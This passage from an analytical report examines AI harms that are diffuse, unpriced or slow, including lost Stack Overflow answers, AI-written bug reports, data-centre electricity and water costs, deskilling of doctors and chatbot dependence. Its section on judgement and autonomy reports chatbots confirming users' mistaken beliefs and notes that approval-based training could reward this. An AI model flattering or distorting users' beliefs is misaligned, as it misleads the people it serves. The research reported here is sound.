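The cause of the omission is clearest for incident databases, whose definition of an incident excludes harms without a date. But journalists' choices about what to report might have left much the same gap under any definition. The OECD's monitor could help separate the two causes, because it takes its material from the news but its definition allows for a series of events. It holds over 17,000 incidents, according to Rowe and colleagues. If slow harms are as rare there as in the 499 incidents, news coverage is probably a bigger cause of the gap than the databases' definition.

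Copying is just as well documented, but it mostly spreads existing omissions. There is evidence that looking for a culprit leads lists to leave out lost autonomy, but much less evidence that it leads them to leave out lost income. The developers' lists are consistent with a preference for easy tests, but this is only a correlation. Judging severity by event, allowing one category per harm and keeping a category for leftovers can each distort a count. Their effects on the lists remain conjecture, because none of these studies compared a list made under such a rule with one made without it.

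Governance documents may omit some harms for a more ordinary reason. AGORA collects texts that deal directly with AI, and legislators may have left other harms to other laws. Competition law can restrain a dominant AI company, and a water permit can limit a data centre, without either mentioning AI. Drafters gave this kind of reason for making discrimination an optional risk to consider in the EU's Code of Practice. The explanation is reasonable for water, at least in a district that has a water regulator, but poor for the radiologists, because it is hard to name any law that requires someone to check whether they can still read a scan unaided.

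## Harms spread over many people and missing from prices

Suppose a data centre drains a village's wells. The villagers know what they have lost and are few enough to meet in one hall. But groundwater may cost the data centre's owner only the electricity needed to pump it, so the owner has little financial reason to use less.

The shopping assistant's users suffer a diffuse harm, which is large in total although each of them loses only $20. The villagers suffer an unpriced harm, because their loss never appears in the data centre's accounts. Harms often have both features, but not always. A factory that slightly dirties a million homes and pays a tax equal to the damage causes a diffuse harm that is priced, whereas the villagers' empty wells are a concentrated harm that is unpriced. A harm that is both diffuse and unpriced is the least likely to gain an owner, because the people it hurts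 have little reason to complain and whoever causes it has little reason to stop.

### Why large groups with small losses stay quiet

The economist Mancur Olson explained the victims' silence in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that members of a large group usually won't organise, even when they would all benefit, unless somebody compels them to contribute or rewards them separately for doing so. Many scholars had assumed that the shared benefit was enough.

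Suppose an action costs C and brings a group a total benefit of V, and one member receives a fraction F of that benefit. That member will pay for the action alone only if F × V is greater than C. A $1 million campaign against the shopping assistant's biased advice could save users $2 billion a year, but each user's share is only $20. No user would pay for the campaign alone, and each can hope to benefit without contributing, which is called free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives air pollution as a case so serious that governments pass laws about it.

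The assistant's maker keeps all of its commission, so it would be willing to spend $1 million on lawyers and lobbyists to protect that income. Small groups of companies can also reward members who contribute to a common cause. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics describes the typical result as the "exploitation of the great by the small".

Olson's prediction is too strong for some groups. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that it became known as the "zero contribution thesis", and her research documented exceptions, such as villages that manage shared forests and irrigation themselves. Wikipedia's unpaid editors are another. People also organise when a few of them have lost a great deal, as the founder of Mothers Against Drunk Driving had. The theory works best for losses like the shoppers' $20, which are too small to motivate people to organise.

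### Taxes, bargains and ordinary competition

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou discussed costs that a business imposes on others, such as the damage done when sparks from a railway engine set fire to nearby woods. The railway considers only its own costs, so it runs more trains than it would if it also paid for the trees. Pigou's best-known remedy is a tax equal to the damage that each additional unit of the activity causes.

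Ronald Coase objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that stopping a harm also hurts somebody. One of his examples was a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. Suppose the damage is $100 a year and a fence costs $60 a year. The fence will be built whether or not the rancher is liable for the damage. If he is liable, he will pay for it, and if he isn't, the farmer will pay for it to save the crops.

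This result holds only when bargaining costs little. Coase stressed that real bargains are often too expensive to make, and then it matters a great deal whom the law favours. A hundred million shoppers can't negotiate with the assistant's maker. Coase also warned that government action has its own costs, which can exceed the harm.

A pecuniary externality is a loss that reaches people through market prices and sales. Economists don't normally regard it as a reason to intervene, because other people in the market gain. When a new café takes customers from an old one, for example, the old café's owner loses money, but the customers get something they prefer. Whether open knowledge sites and electricity customers have a real grievance depends largely on how much of their loss is pecuniary.

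### Interests that a whole society holds

Some harms are hard to describe as a sum of individual losses. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. A biased face recognition system harms an individual when it leads to discrimination against that person, and it causes collective harm when this happens to many people of colour. It also harms society, because everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats people equally.

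Smuha names three problems that may keep individuals from challenging a harmful practice. They may not know about the harm or be able to prove its cause (the knowledge gap problem). Their own loss may be too small to justify the expense of a challenge (the threshold problem, which is close to Olson's point). Or they may have accepted the practice because they gain from it (the egocentrism problem).

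Societal harm also tends to appear late and to come from many repetitions of a practice, each of which may do little damage. Smuha proposes dealing with it on the model of EU environmental law, which lets members of the public obtain information and challenge some decisions without showing that they were personally harmed. In *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis for Sweden's trade agency, Lund argues that EU rules still don't cover the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

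The idea's weakness is that claims about what society wants are hard to check. A person who has lost $20 can say whether the loss matters, but it is unclear who could confirm a critic's claim that society has an interest in varied prose.

### Questions and readers lost by open knowledge sites

Programmers have used Stack Overflow since 2008 to ask one another questions in public. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports, from the site's own counts, that users posted 2.18 million questions in 2016, 1.34 million in 2022 and about 109,000 in 2025. They posted 1,442 in July 2026, down from 207,204 in March 2014, the busiest month.

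The decline began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Questions fell by 39% in the six years to 2022, and users had long complained of hostile moderation. But questions then fell by 92% in three years, and it is hard to attribute that faster decline to a problem that already existed.

The kinds of questions also changed. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used a language model to classify 54,600 questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Questions also shifted from common topics toward rare ones, and Han and colleagues found no similar shift in topics from 2019 to 2022.

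Hard questions have declined too, though more slowly than easy ones. Their share has grown, but the total is much smaller, so the larger share doesn't show that AI has taken over the easy questions and left the valuable ones. The shares come from questions about the programming language Python. If they held across the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from roughly 200,000 in 2022 to under 60,000 in 2025.

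Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed groups of users from a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after. People who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more. Their answers became more like ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. People who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers. Kim and colleagues point out that a private conversation with a chatbot does not add to a searchable archive and that other users cannot correct it. Even if the asker is satisfied, the next person with the same problem cannot look up that conversation.

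The best causal evidence about Wikipedia concerns AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google puts above its search results. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not show them to most European readers by default until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German, and made a similar comparison with French. By December 2024, English articles had lost about 5% of their search visits relative to the other languages, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

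The comparison removes any decline that affected all three languages alike. It may understate the effect on people who saw an AI answer, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google did not show AI Overviews for every search. Google disputes the measure of referrals (Southern, 2026, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*).

Fewer visits don't necessarily make Wikipedia a worse encyclopedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, fears that fewer visits will lead to fewer volunteers and donors (a warning quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*), but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured neither. The shortage of new editors also predates chatbots by years. A student report by Gibbons, Vetrano and Biancani cites the foundation's finding that Wikipedia became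 much worse at keeping new editors between 2005 and 2007. Forum users were already discussing the loss of readers in 2017, in *Wikipedia pageviews still in decline*.

In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, reports that Wikipedia had 36% fewer new registrations a month in 2025 than in 2016. Henner blames a generation that scrolls instead of searching, and calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". That seems the fairest explanation of Wikipedia's decline, but AI looks much more like the main cause of Stack Overflow's.

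By the four-part test, the data on these harms is excellent, since both sites publish detailed counts. The foundation also has a mission to keep Wikipedia going and a budget of $208.6 million, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). But it lacks power. It sells companies faster bulk access to its articles, but this earned only $8.3 million last year, about 4% of its budget. It has begun to limit automated copying, but can stop only about 30% of abusive requests. Copyright settlements are unlikely to help much, because the volunteers publish under licences that allow reuse with credit.

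The paid access is the kind of bargain Coase described, and it is feasible because one foundation can negotiate with a few companies on behalf of thousands of editors. Stack Overflow's owner also made an agreement with OpenAI in 2024, but the people who had answered the site's questions were not parties to it. The public body that comes closest to owning this harm is a competition authority. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was using publishers' content for AI on unfair terms. Such a case can protect publishers from a dominant company, but it doesn't oblige anyone to keep programmers' answers public.

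### Checking work passed to maintainers, reviewers and judges

Much of the software that companies rely on is open source, so anyone can use the code and propose changes. Each project has maintainers, many of them unpaid, who check bug reports and proposed changes. Writing a plausible report used to take some knowledge and effort, which limited how many the maintainers received. AI has reduced the effort of writing a report more than the effort of checking one.

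Suppose that a project pays rewards for real bugs, and that a report costs ten cents to send and takes half an hour to check. For someone with a one in a thousand chance at a $500 reward, the expected reward is 50 cents, which is more than the cost of sending the report. The maintainer loses half an hour, but the sender bears none of that loss. If only 5% of reports describe real bugs, maintainers spend ten hours checking reports for each real bug they find.

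Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, studied more than two million proposed changes and problem reports from 294 projects. They used trends from before 2025 to predict what would have happened without widespread AI use. In 2025, the number of proposed changes rose and the share that maintainers accepted fell. For people who contributed only once, the accepted share was 18% lower than predicted. This method attributes every unusual change in 2025 to AI, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Maintainers' own accounts agree with the direction, though, and one complained of "doing free work for robots to validate their code".

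Some projects have responded by accepting work only from people they invite, or by refusing outside reports of security flaws. Afroz and colleagues argue that this protects maintainers now but keeps out the newcomers who would later replace them. The harm would then spread to everyone who uses the software, years afterwards and with no obvious connection to the original reports.

*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Reports with visible AI involvement rose from 0.7% of the total in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, since people don't always disclose that they used AI. Among the AI-involved reports that maintainers ruled on, the share they confirmed as real bugs rose by about five percentage points a quarter.

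The same change happened at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The project ended its reward programme in January 2026 after the share of security reports it could confirm fell below 5%. By April the share had recovered to about 16%, roughly its level before the flood of reports. In October the project's maintainer described the reports as "high volume, high quality".

Better reports waste less of maintainers' time but can increase their total work, because a maintainer can close a false report but has to fix a real bug. The fix makes the program safer for the millions of people who use it, while a few volunteers do the work in their evenings. It would be odd to call a correct security report a harm, but the labour it requires is still unpriced.

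Senders could do more of the checking themselves. Liu and colleagues submitted 53 reports of AI-discovered bugs after verifying the claims and making sure others could reproduce the bugs. Maintainers had accepted about 70% of these reports at the time of writing, whereas about 26% of reports in the whole dataset were confirmed. Maintainers also rejected 24% of the demonstrations that reporters had generated with AI, compared with 5% of other demonstrations. A rule requiring senders to do this work would put the burden on the people who can most easily reduce it.

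Academic reviewers face a similar problem, since few journals or conferences pay them. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues found that researchers who appeared to have started using language models posted at least a third more papers. They also found that polished writing had become a worse guide to quality, so reviewers have lost a quick way to judge a manuscript. Some reviewers appear to be using AI to write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated in November 2025 that AI had written about 21% of the reviews for ICLR, a large machine learning conference.

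Courts are in a stronger position, and by any reasonable standard they own the harm. Judges have a duty to check what they rely on, public money to do it with, and the power to punish people who waste their time. In September 2025 a California appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 for filing a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were false. The money went to the court, though, and the other side received nothing, partly because its own lawyers had missed the false quotations.

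Software maintainers have some of that power, since they can refuse submissions or ban the people who send them. But they can't make an AI company change its product, and they usually have no budget. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may help a little. From December 2027, manufacturers that find a flaw in an open-source component of their products must report it to the maintainer and share any fix they have written. That duty does not apply to people who send in AI-written reports in the hope of a reward.

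### Sameness among people who use the same models

Help from an AI model may improve each writer's story while making the stories of thousands of writers more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some could get one story idea from GPT-4, others could get up to five, and the rest worked alone. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and more enjoyable on average, with the largest gains among the least creative writers. But these stories were about a tenth more similar to one another on an automated measure.

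Later research has mostly confirmed the effect for this kind of task. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed five earlier experiments. In one, participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with all of the ideas from people who didn't use it. Nine ChatGPT users independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

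The effect may also last after people stop using the tool. *When ChatGPT is Gone* (2024), by Qinghan Liu and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 61 students did creative tasks over a week. Half of the students used ChatGPT. When they lost access to it, their performance returned to normal, but their ideas were still unusually similar to one another's 30 days later. The sample was small, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone bases a policy on it.

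People can use AI without their stories becoming more alike. Wan and Kalman (2025) changed Doshi and Hauser's design by having the model generate story ideas in the style of ten different invented characters. People who used these ideas wrote stories as varied as those of people who worked alone. The sameness in the original study may therefore have come more from giving everyone the same default assistant than from AI in general. But most people use the default, and an AI company gains little by making one user's answers different from another's.

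The best evidence that somebody loses comes from *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025). Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles and sped up the Americans' writing more. Outside such experiments, it is much harder to show that readers now have less variety, or that having less has hurt them.

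This case closely fits Smuha's egocentrism problem. Each writer consents to the help and benefits from it, so no writer has a complaint. The loss falls on readers and their shared culture, and scoring texts one at a time misses it. By the four-part test, no institution has a duty to preserve variety in writing, and only researchers running occasional experiments collect data on it. A school or publisher could change its own rules, but that would have little influence on everyone else.

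### Electricity bills and water near data centres

Electricity is the easiest of these cases to measure. PJM runs the power grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States and holds auctions that pay power stations in advance to be available. The price was about $29 per megawatt per day for the year from June 2024 and $270 for the following year. It reached a legal cap in each of the next two auctions. PJM's independent market monitor simulated three of the auctions without data centres' demand and estimated that this demand had added $23.1 billion to their cost, nearly half the total.

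If all 67 million people shared that cost equally, each would pay about $115 a year, or a little under $10 a month, though in practice businesses pay some of it. This diffuse harm is almost the same kind as the shoppers', with the important difference that the household receives a monthly bill with a number on it.

US states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 generally had smaller price increases, according to *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025). A grid has large fixed costs, and new customers who use spare capacity help to pay them. Once the spare capacity runs out, supplying more customers requires new power stations and lines. Virginia's legislative auditors concluded in 2024 that data centres were paying their share at the time, but that rising demand could add $14 to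 $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

Part of the increase is a pecuniary externality. If a data centre outbids a household for scarce electricity, the higher price rations supply as prices normally do, and the owners of power stations gain what customers lose. But if a utility builds a line for one data centre and charges all its customers for it, households bear a cost that somebody else caused, much as the villagers do.

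State utility commissions exist to deal with this question. They have paid staff and a legal duty to keep rates reasonable. Utilities must give them detailed accounts, and the commissions can refuse a proposed rate. Many states also have a consumer advocate, an office that represents household customers in rate cases. This solves Olson's problem, because nobody has to persuade a million households to contribute $1 each for a lawyer.

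Commissions have used these powers. In July 2025, Ohio's commission required large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they had reserved, whether or not they used it, for up to 12 years. That November, Virginia's commission approved a separate rate class for very large customers, which begins in 2027. Voters can also intervene. Georgia elects its utility commissioners, and in November 2025 two challengers who had campaigned on electricity bills defeated the incumbents. A year later, electricity bills were an issue in the US midterm elections.

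So the harm has an owner, though an imperfect one. State commissions do not control PJM's auctions, which are federally regulated, and they sometimes approve special contracts whose terms the public can't see. In *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings and argued that such contracts let utilities shift data centres' costs onto other customers. A commission can own a harm and still get the price wrong, but a household that thinks this has happened can identify the institution responsible and, in some states, vote against its commissioners.

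Institutional responsibility for harm from water use varies much more from place to place. Virginia's auditors found that most data centres there use no more water than a large office building, while a few use far more. The harm depends on whether one of these heavy users opens in a dry district. In parts of Texas, landowners may pump groundwater with few limits even if a neighbour's well runs dry, although local districts can restrict them. Other places require permits and charge for every gallon.

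Data on water use are also harder to get than data on electricity use. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use secret from a newspaper. The city dropped the case in 2022, and the records showed that Google's data centres had used more than a quarter of its water in 2021. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required data centres to report their water use.

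| Harm | Duty | Data | Budget | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of public questions and answers | Weak | Yes | Partly | Weak |
| Unpaid checking by software maintainers | Weak | Partly | Weak | Partly, over submissions only |
| False citations in court | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Sameness of writing and ideas | No | Occasional experiments | No | No |
| Household electricity bills | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, split between state and federal bodies |
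| Local water use | Varies by district | Often secret | Varies by district | Varies by district |

### Benefits, competition and the cases that survive

AI tools also have diffuse benefits, which Coase would insist on counting alongside the harms. These benefits may well outweigh the harms. A programmer who once waited hours for a stranger's reply now gets an answer in seconds. Across everyone who writes software, the time saved could easily be worth more than the questions missing from Stack Overflow.

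The benefit isn't always so clear. PPC Land reports a field experiment with 1,065 people in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by about 40% when they appeared, but did not measurably improve how users rated the experience. Even when the net benefit is large, there is still a reason to put a price on the harm. Cars are useful, but regulators still limit their exhaust because otherwise few drivers would pay extra for a cleaner engine.

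Competition is a better defence for AI companies when it comes to open knowledge sites. Wikipedia took readers from printed encyclopedias, and hardly anyone thought it owed their publishers compensation. A lost visit is not a wrong if the reader preferred the alternative, although Wikipedia's articles helped make that alternative possible. The cost of automated copying is easier to call a harm, because donors pay for servers that AI companies use. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, count more than 88 billion views by bots in 2025, though not all the bots belonged to AI companies.

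Competition does not fully excuse the loss of public answers, because a later reader cannot choose an answer that nobody posted. How much the loss matters depends on whether people and models still need such answers. If future models can learn about new software from its documentation and by running the code, the loss will be small. If they can't, everyone will discover the gap at about the same time, and no institution will have been responsible for preventing it.

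Neither defence works well for unpaid checking. A person who sends a false bug report has not offered the maintainer a better product, and hoping for a reward or reputation is a poor excuse for wasting the maintainer's time. The problem also grew sharply in 2025, so it is difficult to blame on an older trend. Of the harms in the table, this one has the strongest case for being both real and without an adequate owner. However, the share of bad reports is falling, so the main question may soon be who pays for useful work.

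Utility commissions are responsible for electricity bills, whatever one thinks of their decisions, so the bills are not an unowned harm. In some districts, no institution is responsible for the harm to water supplies. No institution anywhere is responsible for the sameness of writing, but experiments have so far measured only how similar the writing is, and an institution that took on the problem would first have to find out what readers had lost.

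## Harms that build up slowly

Some harms from AI build up over months or years, with no single event that marks them. A household sees a higher electricity price on its next bill, but a slow harm may take years to become noticeable. By then, people may struggle to say when it began or what caused it.

In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon explains how such damage stays out of view. He defines slow violence as "a violence that occurs gradually and out of sight". One example is the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide factory in Bhopal, India. According to *Rob Nixon*, a summary of the book by the Norwegian university HVL, the gas killed thousands of people and the pollution will affect the city's inhabitants for decades. Reporters could cover the night of the leak, but the later illnesses have no single date to report on.

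Delay also protects whoever caused the damage. In the Social Text interview *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, Nixon argues that people who dump toxic electronic waste can "wash their hands" of the deaths, because everyone has forgotten the dumping by the time people die of it.

The radiologists' decline is hard to see in much the same way as the harms Nixon described, because no single event marks it. But Nixon was writing mainly about poor communities with little political power, and "violence" is too strong a word for what happens to radiologists who get less practice.

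### Accumulation, delay and tipping points

Slow harms develop in different ways and need different kinds of monitoring. Some accumulate steadily, as when a skill weakens a little every year. Regular measurements will eventually show the trend.

Other harms appear only after a delay. An employer that stops hiring junior programmers may lose nothing for years, then find that there are no senior ones to hire because nobody trained them. Someone would have to count the junior programmers to notice the problem early, because yearly measurements of software quality would not show it.

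A harm can also reach a tipping point by small steps. Suppose a hospital has forty radiologists and needs ten who can read scans unaided to keep its emergency department open when the software fails. Thirty could lose the skill, one at a time, with no effect on patients, but if one more loses it, the next software failure will close the department. The trend matters less here than the distance to the threshold, which the hospital may not know.

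### How long a 2% decline stays hidden

Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to look for polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Suppose that a group of doctors finds a polyp in 30% of patients without software, and that regular use of AI makes this unaided rate fall by 2% of its value each year. To detect a fall from rate p to rate q, researchers need roughly this many examinations in each of the two periods they compare:

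n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The figure 7.85 gives them an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Time since the software arrived | Unaided detection rate | Examinations needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 29.93% | 6.8 million |
| One year | 29.4% | 91,000 |
| Five years | 27.1% | 3,900 |
| Ten years | 24.5% | 1,000 |

A company that tests its software with doctors for six weeks before release has no realistic chance of seeing the decline. The formula treats every examination as independent, but results from the same doctor tend to be similar, so a real study would need even more examinations. The company would also normally measure how many polyps the doctors find with the software, and that number may well rise.

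A yearly survey would be much more likely to detect the decline in doctors' skill if it tested them without the software. With 5,000 unaided examinations a year, starting just before the software arrived, a statistician who fitted a line through the results would have about an 80% chance of detecting the decline by the fourth year. A questionnaire asking doctors whether they felt less skilled would be cheaper, but they might not know that their skill had declined.

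The survey also needs a comparison group. Suppose better cameras raise every doctor's detection rate by 2% a year, enough to offset the skill that AI users lose. The AI users' unaided rate would stay at about 30%, and their hospital would see nothing wrong. Doctors with the same cameras but no AI would reach 33% after five years, and only a comparison with them would show the loss. Once every hospital has bought the software, no such doctors are left, so someone has to plan the comparison early, for instance by introducing the software in different hospitals in different years.

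### Doctors' skill at finding polyps

The strongest evidence that AI can weaken doctors' unaided performance comes from four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction (795) and the three months after (648). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5; Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

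That is a relative fall of about a fifth in three months, which seems too fast for experienced doctors to have lost their skills. A lapse in attention is more plausible. According to Scientific American, Budzyń's team suggested that constant exposure to such tools can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused". In an earlier experiment, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on.

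The study was observational, so a change in patients or season could explain some of the decline. The later group did include more men, but men have more adenomas, so this difference would, if anything, have hidden part of the decline. Zhou thinks it matters that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Doctors found nearly the same average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both groups.

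In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors perform after AI assistance is removed. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they were using it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI (39.5%, up from 31.9%) but showed no clear gain or loss after its removal.

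Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work. The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a modest loss. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The software also didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much.

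Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline. They point out that doctors may improve anyway over three years, which could mask a loss, as the better cameras did in the example above. An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. So there is decent evidence that unaided performance drops quickly among doctors who alternate between working with and without AI, but hardly any that it declines slowly over years. None of these studies tested radiologists.

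### Learning with AI tutors

Students could fail to learn a skill in the first place. Two randomised trials reported in 2026 found gains among pupils who had AI tutors, but neither shows that the AI itself caused the gains.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Google's AI tutor in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the other classes, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who started out stronger gained more. Teachers designed the lessons. Students worked in pairs on tablets or computers that the other classes did not use, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the equipment and the paired work.

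*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students who used the Khan Academy practice site with an AI tutor gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as students typically gain from the site without AI. The most likely reason for the similar gains is that students seldom used the tutor. The median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

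Whether a tutor helps probably depends a lot on how students use it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment in which high school students in Turkey used GPT-4 to practice mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did better than the control group during practice, but scored 17% worse on an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

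These trials are better evidence about the first term with a tutor than about ten years of schooling with one. Even *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a trial with more than 6,000 American students, gave its delayed test after only a week.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 adults, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned people to a text chatbot or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led people to chat more. On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks and also socialised slightly less. Every participant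 had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether chatbots caused either change.

Later experiments came closer to testing the cause. Mohit Chandra and colleagues (2025) followed 149 people for five weeks. Those asked to use chatbots for social and emotional support became more attached to AI than those who kept their usual habits. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, some of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, varied how relationship-seeking a model was in trials with 3,532 people in total. Moderately relationship-seeking models produced the most attachment, and a month of use had no detectable benefit for people's psychological or social health.

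The experiments therefore show that a chatbot's design can make people more attached to it within weeks, but not that the attachment then grows for years or leads to the crises behind the lawsuits described earlier.

### Entry-level jobs

Payroll records can show a slow change in employment month by month. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, which handles pay for millions of American workers. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. A later version of the paper put the fall at 16%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The researchers compared workers within the same companies, so a bad year at one company cannot explain the result.

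A second study, by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum (2025), used résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 American companies. Junior employment fell at companies that adopted generative AI, relative to those that did not, mainly because the adopters hired fewer people. Jobs lost this way are especially easy to miss because nobody is dismissed.

Critics object mainly to the timing. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, before most employers had used a language model. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the overall mix of American occupations had not changed much faster than in earlier periods of new technology. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found that language models had almost no effect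 on pay or hours through 2024.

These findings are compatible. A fall in employment among people in their early twenties in a few occupations would hardly affect the national mix, and a study of existing workers would miss people who were never hired. The American payroll evidence makes it fairly likely that AI has affected young workers, though interest rates probably account for some of the fall. All of these figures describe 2025 or earlier, when AI agents could do much less than they can now, so they are a poor guide to what happened to the graduates of 2026. Payroll data also leave out most freelance illustrators.

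### Judgement and autonomy

Anthropic's researchers searched 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for signs that chatbots weaken people's judgement. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), uses "disempowerment" for cases in which a person forms less accurate beliefs, or makes judgements or takes actions that don't reflect their own values. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's mistaken belief that neighbours are spying on them, or write a message to a partner that the user sends unchanged and later regrets.

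About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. The risk was low in software development, which made up roughly 40% of use, and higher in conversations about matters such as relationships. Users tended to rate the risky conversations more highly, so a company that trained its model on users' approval could make the problem worse.

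This is a count of warning signs, made by an AI classifier using only the text of conversations. It cannot show whether someone who asks Claude about every argument with their partner becomes worse at handling arguments. Finding out would require following the same people for a year or more, along with similar people who don't ask a chatbot, much as in the colonoscopy example.

### What medical boards, schools and labour ministries cover

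Some long-standing institutions already measure skills that AI may be changing. Norway's colonoscopy registry, which supplied Pedersen's data, records how often each doctor finds polyps. Zhou's hospital in California reports each doctor's detection rate and takes steps to improve low ones. But if a doctor always uses AI, the detection rate reflects the doctor and the software together. To detect a loss of skill, a registry would have to record which examinations used AI, and doctors would have to do some without it.

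*Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* recommends reporting errors such as software that misses a polyp. Those reports would improve the software but would not show a doctor's declining skill. That skill matters when the software fails or doesn't suit the patient, though hospitals could reasonably answer that the rest of the time patients care about the combined result of doctor and software.

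Labour ministries have a similar gap in their data. They can count young programmers, but ordinary employment statistics don't record whether an employer replaced a junior post with AI. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation contributed, but it doesn't ask companies that stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off. In the United States, unemployment insurance also misses most graduates who never found a job, because it generally goes to people who have lost one, and these graduates usually haven't earned enough to qualify.

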